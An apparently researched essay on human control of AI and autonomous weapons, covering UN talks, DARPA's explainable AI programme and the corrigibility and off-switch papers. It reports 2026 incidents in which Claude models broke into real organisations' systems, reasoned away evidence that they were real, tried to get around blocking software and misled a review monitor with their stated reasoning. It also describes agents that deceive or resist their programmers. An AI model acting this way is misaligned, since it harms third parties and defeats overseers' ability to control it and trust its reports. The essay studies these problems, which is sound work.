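The experts completed their report in September 2026, and a review conference met that November to decide what to do with it. The convention works by consensus, so any one country could block a decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, and ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describe what governments wanted:

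| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability |
| France | A document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | An "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| United States | Five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
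| Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey | No binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| Russia | No formal negotiations |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations carried on informally to get around its veto. Countries that wanted rules softened their demands in the final hours because, a Brazilian diplomat said, they feared leaving with nothing.

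The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons. Experts will report on it in 2028. The decision does not require the instrument to be legally binding. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by 2026, and the Red Cross had asked for binding rules within a year. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement, while the campaign Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Tegmark complained that countries had only agreed to keep talking.

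A binding treaty is still possible after this result, but the same consensus rule will apply in 2028. Vague wording has been useful under that rule because the United States can read "judgement and control" as close to its own policy and Austria can read it as a demand for more. A treaty would have to settle some of those differences, especially over whether one approval can cover many attacks.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

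The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets a similar requirement for civilian systems. Developers of high-risk AI, such as software for choosing job applicants, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, reject its output and stop it. Employers and other users of the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This closely resembles the balance of ability, authority and responsibility that the Delft researchers proposed in 2021.

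There is no clear evidence that the duty came from the weapons debate. The Act does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", and it excludes systems used only for military purposes. It refers to ethics guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019, which discuss humans in and on the loop, but those terms were common by then. European data protection law is a more likely source. Since 1995 it has restricted decisions made solely by computers, and regulators explained in 2018 that a company could not avoid the restriction by adding a token human check. Lawyers dealing with loans and job applications had therefore encountered the problem of nominal human approval independently of the weapons debate.

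## DARPA's Explainable AI programme

People can reject a computer's bad advice only if they recognise it as bad. From 2017 to 2021, DARPA paid researchers to help users recognise bad advice by building AI systems that explain their decisions. The researchers tested the explanations on thousands of people, with mixed results.

### The analyst and the operator

Gunning and Aha explain in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019) that DARPA had two kinds of user in mind. One is an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge collections of video, pictures and text for suspicious activity. The software raises many false alarms, and it may get worse as its training data become out of date. The analyst has to decide which findings to report and which to investigate further. The other is an operator who sends autonomous vehicles on missions and has to decide which tasks to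 give them next time.

The analyst and the operator are both less rushed than a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. The analyst has some time to study an explanation, and the operator would get one in a review after the mission.

The expert systems of the 1980s could list the rules they had applied, although users often found the list unhelpful. A deep neural network relies on a vast set of numbers adjusted in training, so it has no such rules to list. DARPA assumed that the most accurate methods were often the hardest to explain, and illustrated this with a "notional" graph that was not based on measurements. It funded three kinds of solution: neural networks with parts that people can describe, models with a simpler structure, and experiments that probe a finished model from outside.

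### From explanation to trust

Eleven teams built the systems and their explanations. Another team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. DARPA called the programme "explainable" rather than "interpretable" AI because it wanted to know whether explanations worked for people.

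*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), by Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, set out the psychologists' model. A good explanation should improve the user's mental model, meaning their idea of how the system works and where it fails. A better mental model should improve the user's performance and help them trust the system only when trust is warranted. Hoffman and colleagues presented this as a hypothesis and proposed measuring each step separately. An analyst might find an explanation satisfying but still misunderstand the software, or understand the software but take too long to use it.

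Trust is the hardest of these to measure, because more of it is not always better. In *X-ToM* (2019), a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, asked people to predict which parts of a human body a vision system would detect in new pictures. Suppose the system detects eight parts and misses two. A user who expected six of the eight detections and one of the two misses has 75 per cent justified positive trust and 50 per cent justified negative trust. A user who expected the system to detect everything would score 100 per cent and zero. If researchers only asked users how much they trusted the system, the second user would look like the greater success.

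### Why the classifier reported a cow

A saliency map colours the parts of a picture that most affected a model's answer. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which the programme partly funded, used one to investigate why a standard image classifier had reported that a photograph of several sheep also contained a cow.

RISE hides random parts of the photograph and records the classifier's confidence each time that there is a cow. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid in which every square has an even chance of being clear or black. The software enlarges the grid, smooths its edges and shifts it by a random amount before laying it over the photograph. For this classifier, the researchers used 8,000 masks. The importance of any point in the photograph is then

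S = (f₁m₁ + f₂m₂ + … + f_N m_N) ÷ (N × 0.5)

N is the number of masks, f is the cow score with a given mask, and m is the point's visibility under that mask, from 0 to 1. The 0.5 is the average visibility.

In a simplified example with only four masks, the cow score is 0.6 when a black sheep and a white sheep are both visible, 0.5 when only the black one is, and 0.05 when the black one is hidden, whether or not the white one is visible. Each sheep's importance is the average score when it is visible, which is (0.6 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.55 for the black sheep and (0.6 + 0.05) ÷ 2 = 0.325 for the white one. In the real photograph, the map likewise showed that the classifier had mistaken a black sheep for a cow.

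The map shows where the evidence for a cow was in the picture, but not what that evidence was. Petsiuk and colleagues suggested that the training pictures might have included few black sheep, which is plausible, but the map cannot confirm it. An analyst could still look at the highlighted animal and reject the label "cow".

The researchers also tested whether the map was faithful, meaning that it reflected what the classifier had actually used. They deleted points from the image, starting with those the map rated most important, and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. They preferred this to human judgement because a classifier may recognise a car by the road beneath it, and a person might mark a faithful map as wrong for highlighting the road. On this test, where a lower score is better, RISE scored 0.108, compared with 0.122 for LIME and 0.123 for Grad-CAM, two popular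 alternatives.

The deletion test can mislead because it gives the classifier pictures unlike any it was trained on, and the classifier may respond to the gaps. RISE remains in use partly because it needs no access to a network's internals. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control when comparing the faithfulness of other methods.

### What the user studies found

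Ray, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Explain That?*, had 69 people play a guessing game with an AI system built by SRI International, one of the programme's teams. The system secretly chose one of five similar pictures. Players asked questions about it and had to judge which answers to believe, since the system made mistakes. Most players alternated between sets of games with and without explanations, and each saw only one type. Over 1,469 games, the win rates were:

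| Explanation | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Map of where the system was looking | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| The system's answers to related questions | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| All types together | 64.3% | 69.3% |

The overall gain was about one extra win in 20 games. The maps alone had no statistically significant effect. Related questions probably helped more because players could check the answers against each other. If the system answers that a picture shows five people and also that it shows an empty street, at least one answer must be wrong. Incorrect or unhelpful explanations could make players do worse than having none.

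In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues at Oregon State University studied a simple game in which an AI agent controlled a tank. They divided 124 people with no AI training into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the points the agent expected from each action, a third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Participants predicted 14 of the agent's decisions and then described how it worked.

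Only the group with both explanations described the agent significantly better than the group with neither. But for three of the 14 decisions, the group with both made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. Some participants complained that there was too much to take in. Having both explanations also delayed participants by more than the separate delays from maps and bars combined.

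The bars did reveal a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. The agent appeared never to attack its own side if it had another option, yet it predicted large penalties for doing so in the future. It had learned these estimates during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. Only eight participants noticed the flaw, and all of them had seen the bars.

The Oregon State researchers then changed how people used the explanations by adapting the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s for learning from exercises. Reviewers said what they expected the agent to do, watched what it did, explained why it did so, and recorded what they had learned. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*, compared people who followed this procedure with others who had the same explanations but no procedure. Those who followed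 the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

One of the programme's most useful results suggests that an explanation works better when people have to commit to a prediction first. The timing of the explanation may matter too. Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) found in *Explaining autonomous drones*, a study of simulated drones, that explanations given after a decision had only a small effect on people's ability to tell which drone was better for a mission. They thought explanations given before the decision would be more useful.

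### What DARPA concluded

Matt Turek, who managed the programme in its later years and then ran DARPA's work on matching AI decisions to human values, summarised the results in *Explainable AI (XAI)* in July 2021. The studies involved 12,700 participants, of whom researchers supervised 1,900 directly. People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. The effort of interpreting them could also make people perform worse.

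Turek also reported that letting people advise a self-driving system increased their trust more than explanations alone did. Their advice also made the driving safer.

Some studies outside the programme were less encouraging. Researchers working with the company Feedzai gave professional fraud analysts three popular kinds of explanation, including LIME. According to AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023), none improved the analysts' decisions compared with showing only the model's prediction. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that such methods have mostly helped developers find faults, although DARPA intended them for end users. It also cites research in which explanations from language models made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong.

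That seems to contradict Turek's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difference may be whether people can check the explanation. A player who sees the system counting shadows as people has a reason to doubt its answer, but a fluent paragraph supporting a false answer may offer nothing to check.

### Convincing but unfaithful explanations

The most serious criticism of explainable AI is that an explanation can persuade people even when it doesn't reflect how the model works. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust a flawed system if it came with a misleading explanation, although its decisions were the same. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), even random saliency maps did not significantly reduce people's trust in a model's predictions.

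Saliency maps can mislead researchers too. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced very similar maps. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects in the picture, so they looked sensible whatever the network had learned.

Asking users whether they are satisfied does not solve this problem. Hoffman and colleagues tried their satisfaction questionnaire on eight volunteers, who gave good explanations an average of 43 points and bad ones 30. But the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details as well as errors, so a false explanation that was detailed and well written might have scored much better.

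One reply is to use explanations that are part of the model's own calculation. The Oregon State agent chose the action whose bars had the highest total, so the bars showed exactly why it preferred one action to another. However, a separate neural network produced each bar, and the bars did not show how it did so. Because the explanations were so faithful, they also overwhelmed some readers.

Another reply is that users mainly need to predict when a system will fail. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare showed radiologists example scans chosen to teach them how an algorithm diagnosed collapsed lungs. According to Turek, the radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could diagnose the condition. DARPA's operator needs a similar ability when choosing tasks for a vehicle. But users most need accurate predictions in unfamiliar conditions, and their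 predictions may fail there if they have learned a pattern that does not reflect the real cause of the system's decisions.

### Looking for hidden aims

Interpretability researchers working on alignment study what a model computes, even if an ordinary user couldn't follow the explanation. Their work is often meant for specialists deciding whether a model is safe to release. Some also try to find out whether a model is hiding its aims, which DARPA's programme did not generally do. A model that behaved well only during trials could produce reasonable saliency maps for every test picture, and the reasons it gave for its behaviour might be part of the deception.

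The tank agent is a small, harmless example of why looking inside can help, because its exaggerated penalties barely showed in its behaviour. The programme came closer to the problem of hidden aims in its work on poisoned classifiers. An attacker can train a classifier to work normally until a particular mark appears in a picture, and then give the wrong answer. With IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, DARPA tested a Carnegie Mellon University tool for finding such triggers. As of September 2020, a person using the tool did better than automated systems. Attackers plant these triggers deliberately, but alignment researchers also worry about aims that nobody intended and that no single mark would reveal.

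By 2026 researchers could identify many of the concepts that large language models represent and trace parts of some calculations. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered an aim that colleagues had deliberately trained into a model. Those three had access to the model's internals and training data, while the fourth could only question the model. Much of what happens inside the largest models remains unexplained, and no method can yet establish that a model has no hidden aim.

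### What alignment research took from it

The clearest transfer came through a team that was led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN and included researchers from MIT. They matched individual neurons in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could explain why it had identified a bicycle. David Bau, who worked on this kind of analysis at MIT, continued to work on interpretability and later helped to locate where a language model stores certain facts and to change them. According to the 2022 paper on that work, DARPA's Explainable AI programme and an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy both helped to fund it.

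Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who worked on the poisoned classifiers, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. His career links this work to AI safety, but it isn't evidence that any particular idea carried over.

People interested in alignment knew about the programme early on, and a LessWrong post, *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, drew attention to the call for proposals. But much of the interpretability work at AI companies had other origins. In 2015, Chris Olah, who later led some of the best-known work at OpenAI and then Anthropic, was already publishing pictures of what neurons respond to. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that methods for visualising networks and matching their parts to concepts existed when DARPA planned the programme. Researchers in the programme and at the companies both drew on that earlier work, which may explain the techniques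 they share.

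## How alignment research came to define control

An explanation can help a person decide to stop a machine, but the decision has no effect if the machine blocks it. Alignment researchers took up this problem between 2014 and 2016, when three papers introduced ideas that the field still uses: corrigibility, scalable oversight and the off-switch game.

### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, began with an agent that chooses actions to score as high as possible on some measure, called its utility function. Like the imaginary ship's gun that earned points for destroying missiles, such an agent has a reason to resist correction, perhaps by convincing its engineers that it already has the function they meant to give it. It may understand that they made a mistake and still have no reason to help them fix it.

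Three of the four authors worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2014), described the work as a new problem area. The authors wanted a corrigible agent to obey a switch, but also to avoid manipulating its programmers, to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and to make sure that any new systems it built were corrigible too.

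They studied a small version of the problem, in which an agent acts, its programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. It earns points for its task if nobody presses the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose the task is worth 10 points and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the button. By giving up one point of the task's value, the agent could reassure them falsely and cut that chance to 10 per cent, or alarm them and raise it to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are:

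| Reward for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Reassure them falsely | Alarm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

The agent behaves well only in the middle row, where it expects about as much from being shut down as from carrying on. That balance is hard to maintain, because an agent that has a stroke of luck with its task would again have a reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a method, based on work by their co-author Stuart Armstrong, that adjusts the shutdown reward after each action *a*. It adds

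f(a) = E[task score if nobody presses] − E[shutdown score if somebody presses]

where E means the expected value, given that action. The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and will not pay anything to change the odds.

The method fails in two ways. An agent that writes software for construction machinery would make no effort to ensure that the machines stop when someone presses the button, because the adjustment compensates it for any points it would lose by leaving them running. The agent may also press the button itself. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails, so just watching is worth 5 on average. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The expected score if nobody presses the button is then 10, so the adjustment gives the agent 10 points on tails as well.

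Soares and colleagues had no solution and called the problem "wide-open". A decade later, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reported little progress in defining goals that were both useful and corrigible. Nayebi (2026) still used the 2015 conditions as the definition of corrigibility.

The 2015 paper also rejected the alternative of penalising the agent for deception or for blocking the button, because the agent would look for forms of deception that the penalty did not cover. The authors thought it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". Nuclear engineers had used locks and sensors because a warhead has no motives to change. Removing an AI's motive to resist would be better than relying on barriers, but until someone knows how to do that reliably, developers need barriers as well.

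### Scalable oversight

People can correct a corrigible machine only if they notice that it has gone wrong. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) included this kind of oversight among five problems that researchers could study with existing machine learning. Their running example was a robot that cleans offices. Its owner wants an office that would still seem clean after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect it that closely after every practice run. Engineers therefore have to train the robot using quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot can pass these checks by hiding the mess under a rug.

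If the training takes 10,000 cleanings and a proper inspection takes two hours, inspecting after every cleaning would take one person about ten working years, while inspecting after one in a hundred would take five weeks. The robot then has to learn from those 100 inspections when it can rely on easily observed signs, such as a lack of visible dirt, in the other 9,900 cases. If the inspectors sometimes lift the rug, it can learn that an office with no visible dirt is not always clean. Amodei and colleagues hoped that rare but reliable checks would even encourage the robot to be open about its work, because the easily observed signs help it to learn only while they predict what the inspectors would conclude.

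The inspectors mainly shape what the machine learns before anyone relies on it, whereas Sheridan's operators watched a machine at work and stepped in when necessary.

The meaning of scalable oversight has since shifted. In the 2016 example, the inspector could recognise a clean office but lacked the time to check each one. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Askell and colleagues, 2022) defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills, so more time might not help. In the paper's experiment, people who could consult an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. This is encouraging, given how often people defer to computers, but an unreliable assistant's mistakes are easier to detect than deliberate attempts to mislead.

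Researchers have proposed several ways to strengthen the supervisor. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes methods that split a hard judgement into simpler ones people can make, and methods that set AI systems against each other. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a 2024 study found that weaker models could judge stronger ones in some conditions, but not when the gap in ability was too large. Other researchers study protocols for using models that may be working against their developers.

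*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) identified no documented case, as of October 2026, in which a leading developer had used a scalable oversight protocol in production, and no literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output, such as code. The fan-out studies had examined a similar question about drones, and the delay they found before operators noticed a problem would probably also matter to someone reviewing code from 20 AI agents.

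### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines why a machine might keep its off switch working. In the game, a robot can switch itself off, announce its plan and let a person decide, or act before anyone can stop it. The robot aims to do what is best for that person but is not sure what that is.

Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −20. The person knows which it is. The robot's expected values are:

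- acting immediately: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to the person: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is worth much more to the robot because the person will allow a good plan and stop a bad one. The robot benefits from the off switch as a house buyer benefits from a survey. It would have no such reason to leave the switch connected if lightning might switch the robot off at random.

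People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. The robot should therefore defer even to a rather poor judge, but not to one who decides by tossing a coin, because deferring would then be worth only 0.5.

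The result depends heavily on how sure the robot is. If it is 99 per cent sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so it should defer only if the person errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. If it is certain that the plan is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 × (1 − e). The robot then has no reason to defer, because deferring cannot improve on acting and is worse if the person ever errs. The calculation is the same whether or not the robot's certainty is justified.

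Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should make a machine's uncertainty accurate, because an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will not be much use. They also thought that a machine should sometimes ignore people. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

The toddler example shows how far the game is from corrigibility as Soares and colleagues defined it. Their agent would shut down whenever the programmers pressed the button, while the robot in the game lets a person stop it only if it rates that person's judgement highly enough. Soares and colleagues had also considered uncertainty and found it insufficient, using the example of an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction but does not know what produces it. The agent might investigate whether opiates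 or stimulants work better, and it might resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it would be uncertain only about how to achieve its goal, not about whether the goal was right.

In the game, this cannot happen because the robot's goal is by definition whatever is good for the person, and the person's decision is evidence of what is good for them. Engineers would have to build that connection into a real machine, and if they got it wrong, the machine might have no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effects of such errors to future work, and pointed out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. The game gives a good reason to build machines that doubt their objectives, but it does not show that such machines would be safe.

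### Supervisors who approve too much

Research on human operators would be most useful to this theory in estimating the probability *e*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, but the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries made theirs when lives depended on the decision. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped that assumption and worked out what the robot would do for any pattern of human error.

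The supervisor's errors will probably lean towards approval because of automation bias. In Linda Skitka's 1999 experiment, about 65 per cent of the students followed a computer's wrong recommendation. If a supervisor approves every good plan and 65 per cent of the bad ones, deferring in the example is worth 7 − 0.3 × 0.65 × 20 = 3.1, which is less than half its value with a perfect judge but still better than acting alone. If the supervisor approves everything, and so is in control only in name, deferring is worth 1, the same as acting alone, and the machine has no reason to keep the off switch working.

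The calculation treats the approval rate as fixed, but supervisors may approve more often as a system becomes more reliable or more persuasive. They may therefore become less useful just as the system's remaining mistakes become harder to spot.

### What the founding papers cite

*Corrigibility* has eight references, mostly to decision theory and earlier writing on AI risk. *The Off-Switch Game* has 13, mostly to AI research, with a few on how companies get employees to serve their interests. Neither paper cites military research or studies of how people supervise automation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged funding for *The Off-Switch Game* from university centres, foundations and the National Science Foundation, but none from a military agency.

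The 170 references in *Concrete Problems* cover many more topics, including control theory and the verification of software that prevents aircraft collisions. They also include a speech dataset from a DARPA research programme, though the paper cites it only to suggest an experiment. The paper does not cite Sheridan or Bainbridge, and its only reference about weapons is an open letter from 2015.

The missing research might have changed at least one passage, in which Amodei and colleagues wrote that systems that only make recommendations "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". This is reasonable for speech software, their example, but a poor guide to systems like Maven. Maven also only makes recommendations, but people under pressure may approve them without much checking.

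Both *Corrigibility* and *Concrete Problems* cite Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which covers military matters more than either paper does. Bostrom discusses the 1946 American attempt to put nuclear technology under international control, and a planning program that US forces used for logistics in the 1991 Gulf War. But these passages are mainly about rivalry between states and the usefulness of AI, not about how operators keep control of a machine. His methods for controlling an AI system include confining it, setting tripwires that shut it down, and shaping its goals.

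There are indirect links to earlier work. *The Off-Switch Game* and *Concrete Problems* both cite the 2016 paper that opens with Wiener's warning about machine purposes. *Concrete Problems* also cites the research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, which in turn cites the four-stage model of automation. Russell also co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, so that paper had at least one author who knew some of the research on operators. But none of the three papers documents a transfer of ideas from that research, which had not examined their central question of whether a machine would have a reason to resist.

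### The open letter of 2015

The one weapons reference, the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), shows that some of the same people were concerned about both subjects. Researchers released the letter at an AI conference on 28 July 2015. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control", a phrase that Article 36 had introduced two years earlier. The letter was Russell's idea, according to GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015). A copy published by Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 20,171 signatures, 2,981 of them from AI and robotics researchers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The AI researcher Toby Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the aim was to help move the UN talks along.

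The letter's argument has little to do with corrigibility. It warned that autonomous weapons would need no rare materials and would become as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs, so terrorists and dictators would get hold of them. A weapon that a dictator uses to kill members of one ethnic group may be doing what its user intends. Amodei and colleagues cited the letter as an example of "abuse", which they distinguished from accidents, the subject of their paper. The letter is good evidence that AI researchers had adopted the campaigners' vocabulary, but not that either group had adopted the other's theory of why machines fail.

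### Faults and wrong objectives

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons attributes failures to causes such as human error, lost communications and enemy cyber attacks. Alignment researchers worry more about a machine that works well but pursues the wrong goal. *Corrigibility* and *Concrete Problems* both use the example of a program that evolved designs for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design instead worked as a radio, picking up a regular signal from nearby computers. No part was broken, and nobody had attacked or misused the program.

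The difference matters because greater capability has different effects on each kind of failure:

| Cause | Example | Effect of a more capable machine |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Interference creates a false missile track | Usually reduces the risk |
| Enemy action | A decoy looks like a warhead | Reduces the risk until the enemy builds better decoys |
| Operator error | A sailor reports a climbing aircraft as descending | May reduce the risk, but may also lead people to check less |
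| Wrong objective | A cleaning robot hides the mess | May increase the risk, because the robot gets better at hiding it |

The categories overlap. A wrong objective usually begins as a designer's mistake, and an operator may then fail to notice it.

### When Claude models entered real systems

Incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to separate these causes. In July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth case. The models were asked to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

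According to TechSpot, Anthropic initially described the incidents as a "failure of operational security". By this account, people had made a mistake with the equipment, and the models had attacked real targets because they thought these were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models were also at fault. Their reasoning was biased, because they explained away evidence that the internet they were using was real, and they were reckless, because they continued the task when this could cause harm. The company regretted relying so heavily on what the models said they believed.

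The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

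Both accounts of failure therefore apply. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But an internet connection does not explain why a model would discount evidence of that connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

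Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal anything, so the incidents also do not fit the classic picture of a machine with a hidden goal. The closest example in *Concrete Problems* is a robot that knocks over a vase because its instructions mention only the box it has to move. Likewise, none of the instructions to the Claude models specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

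The off-switch game helps explain what went wrong. A machine that is sure it is in a simulation sees no harm that a person could prevent, so it has no reason to ask. But the game takes the machine's beliefs as given, while Mythos 5 seems to have reached its belief partly because that belief allowed it to continue. Making a machine uncertain about what people want may not help much if it can reason away its doubts about the facts.

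The evidence on corrigibility is mixed. When researchers replayed parts of the incidents with software that blocked dangerous actions, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried simple ways around the block. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it could not, and then broke into outside systems. This differs from the case that researchers studying the shutdown problem usually assume, in which people want to stop a machine that resists.

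The incidents also exposed a weakness in using AI to oversee AI. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which uses a Claude model to review records afterwards, flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's stated reasoning had misled the monitor, which flagged about 50 per cent when researchers removed that reasoning. Newer monitors that Anthropic built to detect escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably.

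Some of the causes were Anthropic's own decisions. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one partly on exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers this choice a mistake that probably made the model worse in this respect. Like the Army when it shortened Patriot training, Anthropic gave up a safeguard whose value was hard to see at the time. If the armed forces used an agent like this, the Pentagon's directive would not require a senior review, because the directive excludes cyber capabilities.

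This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which built the models, though the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also tested its newer models in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. They took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time they were right, so the test cannot show how often they would take such actions on the real internet.

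## The 2026 dispute over limits on military use of AI models

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, five months before the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems. The Pentagon responded to the refusal by designating Anthropic a risk to national security. Both sides wanted people to control military AI, but they disagreed about who those people should be and what control required.

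### "Any lawful use"

The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history, most of which is undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

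That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the talks but kept those two.

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.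 Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

### The measures against Anthropic

On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company selling boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. Government lawyers later conceded that no law authorised this restriction.

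Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two laws, one of which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had been negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote the four-page memo justifying the designation three days after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box controlled by a hostile party". On 4 March he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said that they were "very close".

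### What other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract language it published was narrower, barring the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons does not require a person to approve each attack. The department can also rewrite the directive, so OpenAI's limit, unlike Anthropic's, could change with it.

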